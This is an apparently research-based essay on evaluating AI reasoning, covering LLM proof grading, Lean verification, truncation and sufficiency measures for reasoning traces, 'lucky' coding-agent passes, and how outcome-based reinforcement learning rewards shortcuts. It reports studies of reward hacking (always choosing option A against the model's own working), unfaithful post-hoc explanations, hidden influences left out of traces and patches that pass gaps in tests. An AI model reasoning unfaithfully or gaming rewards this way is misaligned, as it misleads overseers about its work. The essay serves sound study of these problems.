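Partial credit is harder to judge than a simple verdict. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, making 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts graded each one from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

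Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education. Without them, the best model scored 0.53. Three of the four models examined most closely were also too generous. On average, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.7 too many and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

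The 2025 study asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect on proofs that models had written in the ordinary way, whereas Ospanov and colleagues asked for an exact grade on errors designed to be hard to spot, so these results don't mean that model judges got worse between 2025 and 2026. Ospanov and colleagues also tested a better procedure, in which a model wrote a justification for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly scored those justifications, concentrating on the promising ones. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess from 1.4 points to 0.3. But the procedure needs a reference solution, which research problems don't come with.

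### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker removes doubt about whether a proof is valid. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write proofs for a computer to check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can't verify every result they rely on, and that Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking. Lean's users need to trust only a small core program, called the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura, adds in *Lean* (2026) that people can export a proof and check it independently.

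A checker can't establish that the formal statement means the same as the original question. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another rounds down, so 3/8 is 0. If someone translates the sticker question as 48 − (3/8) × 48 and leaves all the numbers as whole numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that Mia keeps 48 stickers, even though the translation has changed the question.

A mismatch like this can occur whenever a model translates the problem. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step. Someone still has to compare the translated statement, and any definitions it uses, with the original problem, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

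OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows how much reasoning there can be to check. It posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes including repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors.

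About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers of the other 400 or so have to look for errors themselves. A checker will reject an argument with a wrong sign, unless the sign is also wrong in the statement. It would not have caught an error that was later fixed by correcting the statement, because it accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

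A year earlier, requiring formal proofs would have excluded most of the results. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal proofs with ordinary-language proofs on problems from an undergraduate competition. The best formal model they considered proved fewer than 19% of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, proved almost 83% of a sample.

When the task is to produce a proof, it matters less whether the model relied on that proof to reach its answer. A theorem with a valid proof is true even if the model guessed it first and then looked for an argument. Reliance matters when someone treats the written steps as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and therefore of how it will answer later questions.

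### Cutting the trace short

To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning, one can stop the trace early and make the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer after only the first few lines, it didn't need the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a measure called *causal importance of reasoning*.

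Suppose a trace is *T* tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and ends in the answer *y*. Let *pₖ* be the probability that the model answers *y* when it has the question and only the first *k* tokens, and let *p* be the probability when it has the whole trace. Then

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*pₖ*, *p*),

where the sum runs over every cut-off point from 1 to *T*. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *a* and *b* it is

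JS(*a*, *b*) = H((*a* + *b*)/2) − (H(*a*) + H(*b*))/2,

with H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). It is 0 when *a* and *b* are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

The table works this out for a four-option question on which the model starts with a 25% chance of giving its eventual answer.

| The model becomes certain of its answer | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| Before it writes anything | 0 |
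| After a tenth of the trace | 0.05 |
| After nine tenths of the trace | 0.49 |

The middle row shows a weakness of the average. If a model works out the answer in its first few lines and spends the rest of the trace checking it, those first lines were essential, but the score is almost as low as if the answer didn't depend on the trace at all. Plotting *pₖ* against *k* would distinguish the two cases.

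A model can also score low even if it used its written steps. Suppose a model can do the sticker sum without writing, but uses its written steps whenever it has them. When the tester cuts the trace short, the model calculates the answer another way and still gives 30, much as the grandmother would have relied on her family's word. The truncation test shows whether the model needed the trace to get its answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it used the trace.

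A high score says nothing about soundness. A model that gets 1/4 by striking out the 6s depends entirely on that step.

Yu and colleagues pair this with a second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, which concerns whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, giving a cleaned trace *t′*, and ask another model, the verifier, for the answer twice. Once it has both the question *q* and the cleaned trace, and once it has only the trace. If A(·) is the verifier's answer, then

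sufficiency = 1 if A(*q*, *t′*) = A(*t′*), and 0 otherwise.

A trace that calculates 48 ÷ 8 = 6 and 3 × 6 = 18, then subtracts 18 from 48, passes even if the final answer, 30, is deleted. A trace that says only "find the part given away and subtract it" fails, because a verifier that can't see the question doesn't have the numbers it needs.

The researchers acknowledge that this test is lenient, because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. It can even pass by repeating the question, since the verifier can then solve the problem itself. They therefore also use a stricter version that first removes paraphrases of the question from the trace. Failing the lenient version is more informative than passing it, because a trace that fails contains very little that a reader can check.

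Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, after training it by outcome grading on each of 40 reasoning tasks. On 18 of the tasks, causal importance ended up below 0.1. To test whether the traces contributed to the answers, they trained other copies of the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low, those copies did about as well as the ones that wrote traces. On the remaining tasks, the copies that wrote traces were 18 percentage points more accurate on average. This supports the measures, but only for small models and for puzzles that such models can often solve directly.

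### Asking for the answer alone

The most extreme truncation allows no reasoning at all. Mang and colleagues used this *direct-answer probe* to investigate miracle steps, where a correct result appears in a trace without a derivation. They made their small model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable candidates. These included the right answer 83% of the time for problems where the model's earlier solution had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

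The model could therefore often produce the right answer before it had written anything, but the probe doesn't show why. Mang and colleagues doubt that the problems were simply easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a first attempt, even with reasoning. They also doubt that it was guessing, because 64 blind guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the right one only about 6% of the time. They conclude that the model had probably memorised many of the answers.

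Their example suggests that they too quickly dismiss cues in the question as the source of the model's guesses. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012, 506, 675 and 1350, which are about a half, a quarter, a third and two thirds of 2024. The right answer is about two fifths of 2024. A model that had only learned to try simple fractions of a number in the question could produce such a list without having seen the problem. Also, 1012 and 1350 are too large to be answers in that competition, which would be surprising if the model were remembering the problem.

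The gap between 83% and 63% is not very reliable either. The researchers' classification contained only 21 miracle steps, so if the probe used the same cases, the difference is about four problems. Having the right answer among 64 candidates is also far from knowing it, since something still has to select it.

Combining the probe with a contrast pair would help tell the explanations apart. The tester changes 48 stickers to 64 and again asks for the answer alone. A model that memorised the original answer will still favour 30, while one that can calculate without writing out the steps will switch to 40.

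### Planted hints and evidence from inside the network

The truncation test can show that an answer didn't depend on the trace, but not what it depended on instead. A tester who suspects a particular influence can check for it by planting a hint. Suppose the tester adds a note to the sticker question saying that a teacher thinks the answer is 18, and the share of runs that answer 18 rises from 5% to 60%. The note caused most of those answers. The tester then counts how many of the traces that end in 18 mention the note. A trace that presents 18 as the result of a calculation, without mentioning the note, has probably left out the real reason for the answer.

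*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often fail to mention factors that clearly influenced their answers. A hint towards the correct answer is harder to notice, because it raises a model's score. As with altered cues, testers can plant only the hints they think of.

Researchers can also look at the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one the network had used.

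Li and colleagues looked for signs in the activations that a model was using its trace. They asked Qwen 3-4B, a small model, to identify unacceptable requests for music playlists, some of which were hateful or harmful. Halfway through each trace, they inserted a flawed reasoning step. They classed a case as "hard" if the flaw made the model do worse and "easy" if the model ignored it. They took the average difference between the activations for safe and unsafe requests and measured how closely each later step lined up with it.

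In the hard cases, the inserted flaw shifted the activations for several later steps. In the easy cases, the effect was small and soon faded. This difference is partly a result of the design, because the researchers had already sorted the cases by whether the flaw affected the verdict, and a changed verdict must involve some internal change. The new finding is that the change lasted, as expected if later steps build on earlier ones. The experiment covers one small model and one concept, so for now it is better evidence that the method is promising than that it works generally.

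### Coding runs labelled lucky

A coding agent is a model that can search and edit files and run programs, so it leaves a record of actions as well as words. Its final patch consists of its edits, so nobody needs a truncation test to show that the patch depended on them. But the actions might still be a poor way to solve the problem. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs that had passed the tests on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and labelled 122 of them (10.7%) "lucky passes".

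Their software first sorts each action into exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It then merges other successful runs on the same task into a branching map of known solutions, and scores the run being assessed out of 100. Resemblance to the map counts for 65 points. Orderliness counts for 25, and an agent loses some of those points by going back from testing to searching or by repeating a failed edit. Every successful run gets the last 10 points for passing. A run that scores below 47 is "lucky", one that scores 70 or more is "ideal" (20.2% of runs), and the rest are "solid" (69.1%).

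The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The software also sorted them into five types.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Share | Runs with no checking at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick fix, never tested | 19 | 15.6% | 19 |
| Repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 34.4% | 17 |
| A partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 33.6% | 18 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 1 |
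| A valid but different approach | 15 | 12.3% | 2 |

A low score doesn't show that a run could easily have failed. The last row is the clearest example. In one of its runs, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and confirmed that the fix worked, but it scored 37 because its actions covered only 11.3% of the map. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out all 15 runs of this type lowers the lucky share to 9.4%.

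An untidy run can be safe too. On a Django task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the relevant tests and saw them pass at step 43. It then explored files for another 57 steps, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens. The extra steps wasted money, but exploring after a successful test doesn't make the fix lucky. Repeated attempts can also be reliable if the agent has a good test for when to stop.

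Agents went back over broken work in 47.6% of the ideal runs but only 18.0% of the lucky ones, so the "lucky" label doesn't pick out the untidiest runs. The difference is partly because ideal runs tend to be longer. The lucky runs stand out because their blind retries wasted 11.4 steps each time, compared with 2.7 in the ideal runs.

The direct test would be to run the same model on the same task many more times and see how often it fails, but Sahoo and colleagues don't do this. Their appendices vary the settings and the choice of reference runs, but only by re-scoring stored runs. The lucky share was 8.3% with one rebuilt set of references, so it depends partly on which successes go into the map.

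The stored runs contain some evidence about repeated attempts at the same task. Six of the untested quick fixes came from Claude Opus 4.6 working on a single task from scikit-learn, a Python library. That model's pass rate and number of passes imply about 242 runs over the 47 tasks, or roughly five per task, so six successes on one task suggest that it rarely failed there. An agent that repeatedly makes the same short fix and is nearly always right looks more like an expert who doesn't bother to check than like someone who got lucky.

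Comparisons between tasks also count against the label. If low scores marked successes that could easily have been failures, successful runs should score lower on tasks that agents often fail, but Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation between a task's failure rate and the average score of its successful runs. In the label's favour, a closely related score that ignores the outcome separates successful from failed runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. Runs that resemble known successes are more likely to succeed, so it is reasonable to suspect a run with a low score.

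The partial fixes are the most likely to be lucky in the ordinary sense, because a patch that passes only because of a gap in the tests will fail when someone uses the missing feature. Stricter tests, like those that reduced the SWE-bench Verified scores, would show which patches are incomplete. They are most needed for a task from the Requests library, which accounts for 16 of the lucky passes. In two of the runs that Sahoo and colleagues describe, the agent passed without ever editing the source code. Either the tests accepted unrepaired code or the logs missed an edit.

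### Who or what deserves the credit

Varying a question shows whether a system also succeeds in similar cases, but not which part of the system is responsible for the success. Checking the reasoning helps because the ability condition depends on which part is responsible. If the written steps are sound and the answer changes when they are removed, then those steps, which a reader can inspect, are largely responsible for the answer.

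Passing both checks doesn't rule out every kind of luck. A model might subtract two figures correctly and base its answer entirely on that calculation, but have taken the figures from the one genuine copy of a table among a dozen doctored ones, which would make it right by luck in the same way as Barney.

If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, something else produced it. That may be memory, a shortcut, or a sound calculation that the model didn't write down. Adding 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a last digit, for example, is unusual, but it isn't luck. Li and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers found that a network trained to find paths had learned to work backwards from the goal.

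A tester can find out whether an unwritten method is competent by asking for only the answers to a hundred new sticker questions, with different numbers and fractions and with options that don't favour any known shortcut. A model that gets 98 right can solve such questions, even if it makes up every explanation afterwards. But anyone checking a particular answer has to redo the sum, because a derivation that always comes out right on paper wouldn't reveal the two wrong answers.

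## What training on outcomes reinforces

These tests all examine a finished model. Training partly determines whether that model answers by reasoning, memory or a shortcut. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the only training signal is an automatic check of the final result.

### One training update

A widely used method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The training program takes a question, samples a group of responses from the model, and gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. It then converts the rewards into credits:

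credit = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes responses with positive credit more probable and responses with negative credit less probable, in proportion to the credit. The table shows the credits in a group of eight responses.

| Right answers out of eight | Credit for each right answer | Credit for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
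| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | None, as the rewards don't vary | |

Suppose eight attempts at the sticker question include three sound derivations of 30, one lucky guess of 30 and four wrong answers. The guess gets +1.00 credit, the same as each derivation. Rare successes get the most credit, so a guess that is the only right answer of eight to a hard question gets +2.65.

Training on outcomes gives every token of a response the same credit, as *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out. It therefore makes wrong steps more probable when the response happens to end in the right answer, and sound steps less probable when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

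### Why luck tends to wash out

Over many training updates, a method that relies on luck usually fails more often than a sound one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this difference is enough for training to favour sound reasoning on average.

As before, *p* is the share of sound attempts, and α and β are the chances that a sound and an unsound attempt get the right answer. The average reward is μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. A sound attempt beats this average by α − μ, which equals (1 − *p*)(α − β), and an unsound attempt falls short of it by *p*(α − β). In a large group the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), so the average credits are

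- for a sound attempt, (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ;
- for an unsound attempt, −*p*(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative.

If half of 1,000 attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the sound attempts give 450 right answers and the unsound ones 150, so μ is 0.6. Each right answer gets +0.82 and each wrong answer −1.22. The 150 lucky answers get the same credit as the other right answers, but the penalties for the 350 unsound attempts that fail outweigh that credit. The average credit is +0.61 for a sound attempt and −0.61 for an unsound one.

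A checker that makes random mistakes weakens this effect without reversing it. If the checker flips 15% of its verdicts at random, α falls from 0.9 to 0.78 and β rises from 0.3 to 0.36, so sound attempts still receive an average credit of +0.42. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an experiment in which up to 15% of such noise did little harm to training.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome training converges on the right steps if taking them gives a model a large enough advantage in reaching the right answer. A weak model may not have that advantage. If it can set up the right equation but almost never solve it, setting up the equation brings no more reward than guessing, and training may settle on a worse approach.

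The theorem also assumes large groups. If only 5% of attempts are sound, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no sound attempt, and any positive credit in those groups goes to lucky answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses a simplified model with two approaches, in which training can settle on the wrong one before the right one has come up. This could explain why training can raise a model's score on a single attempt, yet leave it solving fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts.

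### Whether the reasoning improves

Some researchers had concluded from this pattern that outcome training only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues replied that pass@K, the usual score for many attempts, flatters the original model because it counts lucky answers. They proposed *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a model judge approves the reasoning. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for the reasoning trace.) If *D* of *G* attempts meet both conditions, the chance that *K* of them chosen at random include at least one is

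1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every right answer. If four of eight attempts are right and the judge approves only one of them, pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model after outcome training. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the original model caught up on pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The original model got the right answer, 480, by luck on a problem about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola. Its solution relied on the false assumption that a rhombus must be a square.

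The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets, which the original model could already solve within a few attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the trained model did no better than the original.

In the researchers' own training run, the share of right answers with approved reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model was getting most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This may be because the update gives no response any credit when every answer in a group is right, so nothing pushes the reasoning to improve.

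All these results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that voted three times on each solution. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it on 720 correctly answered solutions and on copies they had deliberately damaged. The judge accepted 90% of the originals and 92% of the copies with one wrong number in the middle. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference, and two larger judges missed the same kinds of error. The gap between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but 4.1 for newer ones. Taşaltı and colleagues attribute the small gap mainly to judges that approve nearly anything with a right answer, though newer models may also reason better.

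The audit weakens Wen and colleagues' evidence but doesn't overturn it. The judge missed a wrong number that later steps didn't use, which is much like a typo, but it caught the false claim that every rhombus is a square, which ruins the argument. Wen and colleagues also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Still, a judge that misses small errors may overrate solutions that merely look thorough, so the trained model's lead probably reflects some real improvement, but it's uncertain how much.

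### When a shortcut earns more than reasoning

The theorem requires α to be greater than β, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold. The table shows the average credits when half the attempts are sound and α is 0.9.

| How unsound attempts find the answer | β | Sound attempts | Unsound attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
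| Guessing among four options | 0.25 | +0.66 | −0.66 |
| A shortcut that is right as often as sound reasoning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A shortcut that is always right | 1 | −0.23 | +0.23 |

In the last row, training favours the shortcut because sound reasoning occasionally slips and the shortcut never does.

A shortcut can spread even when the premise holds, because the theorem covers unsound attempts only as a single class. Suppose half the attempts reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, 40% guess among four options, and 10% use a shortcut that is always right. The unsound attempts are right 40% of the time overall, so their average credit is negative, as the theorem predicts. But the separate credits are +0.52 for sound reasoning, −0.84 for guessing and +0.73 for the shortcut. As guessing disappears, only sound reasoning and the shortcut remain, and the shortcut gets more credit.

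Training therefore penalises some kinds of luck but not others. Sampling the same question repeatedly penalises guesses, because most of them fail. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer every time, so repeated sampling doesn't penalise it, but training on other fractions does, because striking out shared digits usually gives the wrong answer. If a cue accompanies the right answer throughout the training data, neither more samples nor more questions from that data will penalise relying on it. Memorised answers also go unpenalised as long as training repeats the same questions.

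In the terms used for testing, outcome training selects methods that are safe across the training questions. It selects for sensitivity only if the cue and the truth differ on some of those questions. With α at 0.9, training stops favoring a shortcut once it fails on more than one training question in ten. For the sticker question, a training set could reach that threshold by including enough fractions for which the second-smallest option is wrong.

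### Training on a reliable cue

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested the case where β is 1. They turned grade-school arithmetic problems into four-option questions and always made option A the right answer in training. Only right answers earned a reward, but a model could get one by solving the problem or by choosing A without solving it. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

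Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. According to a model judge, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option on 66% of questions even though its reasoning supported the right answer. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked only at the last number in the reasoning.

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut, possibly because of how the update works. If a model already solves 98% of the problems, about 85% of its groups of eight will be entirely right and will change nothing. A model that solves 67% will have such a group only 4% of the time, which leaves far more failures for a shortcut to improve on. The training schedule also favored the shortcut, since the first stage had the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning. That probably lowered α and made choosing A more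 advantageous.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered on arithmetic but still favored option A on other subjects. On a small set of these other questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs chose A about 84% of the time.

A cue can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones, which it could answer using web searches or Python code. They added a tag resembling a web index label to all the factual questions. When they added the tag to grade-school arithmetic problems after training, the agent's rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so outcome grading would hardly have revealed the change.

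Adding tags that suggested Python to the mathematical questions had no comparable effect. During training, the agent's accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely changed on mathematical ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent learns a false cue for using a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well. Outcome training doesn't discourage needless searches, because they don't reduce the reward as long as the final answer is right.

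Training can strengthen a model's recall of memorised answers even when the rewards have nothing to do with reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies models that had already seen the test questions and whose scores rose after training with incorrect rewards. The models became better at predicting the memorised answers but worse at predicting the questions. A higher score after outcome training therefore isn't enough to show that training improved a model's reasoning.

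### Ties and the policy cliff

When α and β are equal, the reward gives sound reasoning no advantage over the shortcut, so something else must determine which one the model uses. A *policy* is the rule by which a model chooses what to write, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that if two choices are equally good, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either of them the only optimal one.

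Suppose a model can derive an answer or recall it, and both routes always earn 1 point. If deriving earns a bonus of 0.01, the only optimal policy is to derive every answer. If longer responses instead lose 0.01, it is optimal to recall every answer, because recalled answers are shorter. Now suppose an optimal policy divides its choices evenly among *m* tied options. Even the smallest bonus for one option moves a share (*m* − 1)/*m* of all choices to it, which is half for two options and nine tenths for ten.

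Xu uses this to explain a failure he calls the "clever slacker", in which a model may maximise its training reward but fall short of what its designers wanted because the reward left something out. If only the answer counts, finding the answer first and inventing a justification afterwards earns as much reward as reasoning.

*Entropy regularisation* can prevent sudden jumps by giving the model a bonus for varying its choices. The probability of each choice is then proportional to e^(*v*/τ), where *v* is its value and τ sets the strength of the bonus. If two choices have values of 1.00 and 1.01, the model picks the better one about 52% of the time when τ is 0.1 and almost 100% of the time when τ is 0.001. A larger τ makes behaviour change more smoothly, but the model also picks worse options more often.

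These results describe perfectly optimised policies, but real training starts from a particular model, moves in small steps and stops early. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which, as Xu notes, settles ties in favour of its existing behaviour. So in practice, a tie may leave the model mostly unchanged.

An experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* fits this prediction. The researchers trained small coding models with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The tests' errors were systematic, so they couldn't average out like random noise. But the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, and the models improved overall. A wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward didn't favor either.

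### Traces that the answer doesn't need

A model can also earn the same reward whether or not it uses its written steps. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on their 40 reasoning tasks, causal importance (how much the answer depends on the written steps) decreased on 19 tasks, and sufficiency (whether a reader could get the answer from the written steps alone) decreased on 17.

Causal importance and sufficiency after training tended to follow their initial values, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively, as expected if training often leaves existing habits unchanged. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

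On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copies trained to answer without reasoning were about 5 points more accurate on average. In an extreme case, a Llama model learning a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, so nobody could tell from the trace whether its answers were lucky.

The results were different on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The model probably couldn't solve many of these problems without writing out the steps, so attempts with useful steps earned more reward.

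Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions to eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before outcome training, they trained the small model to imitate these steps, without the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

| Solutions imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
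|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The solutions gave the model better habits to start from, which outcome training then strengthened.

The second remedy was to add one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + *w* × causal importance (or sufficiency).

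A weight *w* of 1 worked best. Rewarding either sufficiency or causal importance generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency still rose under a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat the question. But neither measure shows whether the steps are sound, and a model could earn the reward for causal importance by settling on its answer later, which raises that measure.

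### Evidence from larger models

The models in Yu and colleagues' experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 study, tested larger models, and some of its results suggest the opposite. It measured how often a model's answer depended on its written steps. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, the figure was 88% on both a sentiment task and a mathematics task. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.1% and 9% respectively.

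The study identifies this kind of training as the strongest predictor of reliance on the steps, but the pattern didn't hold for Grok or Gemini. It also counts a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 as evidence, which may not be a good example because DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models to imitate the full-sized model's traces. That method is closer to Yu and colleagues' first remedy than to outcome training. Comparisons between finished commercial models can't isolate the effect of outcome training, because the models differ in many other ways.

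Studies that compare versions of the same model give better evidence about the cause, and their results are less encouraging. In *RFEval* (2026), adding outcome training after supervised training consistently made the reasoning of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B less faithful, meaning it was less consistent with the answer or had less influence on it. *FaithRL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, and found that ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully increase the share of steps that the evidence supported.

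Outcome training can also raise accuracy without improving reasoning in models that answer questions about images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that these models' reasoning often became less faithful during training. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome training raised average accuracy, but the share of questions with both a right answer and reasoning consistent with it stayed at about 47%. The whole net gain therefore came from right answers that weren't consistent with the reasoning.

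Wen and colleagues found the opposite on AIME problems, which are close to the best case for outcome training. With 1,000 possible answers, a blind guess is almost never right, and few models can solve the problems without writing out the steps. Questions about images often come with a short list of options, and a model may be able to answer many of them with little reasoning. Unsound attempts succeed more often on such questions, and the reward depends less on the written steps.

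## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

If a shortcut earns as much reward as sound reasoning, one remedy is to reward the reasoning too. The joint reward that Yu and colleagues tried made answers depend more on the written steps, but it didn't check whether those steps were sound. Checking that requires a person or another model to grade the steps, and the grader's accuracy then limits how well the training works.

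### The 2022 comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer and trained it to imitate them. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions that people had written.

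The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often, on 23.5% of problems for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the other. But when the answer was right, the outcome-trained model had made a mistake in its steps 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other. In one case, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

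The researchers then used reward models, which score solutions, to choose the best of 96 attempts. The table shows some of the results.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| A reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

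The paper's summary compares 12.4%, the best result from training directly on final answers, with 3.8% for the best process-based method. But the model with the 12.4% result had never trained on human solutions. The model with the 3.8% result had, and its rate was 3.7% after the same kind of training on final answers. Much of the contrast therefore comes from where the models started. The figures are also rough, since the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one or both human raters had to find the mistake.

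The third row is surprising because that model was trained without human judgements of individual steps. Its reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. A second reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

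Their explanation is that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. On these problems a bad step rarely leads to a right answer, so looking for bad steps is a good way to predict the outcome. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. For example, if the right answer to a multiple-choice question were always the second-smallest option, a reward model could predict outcomes perfectly from the options and learn nothing about the steps.

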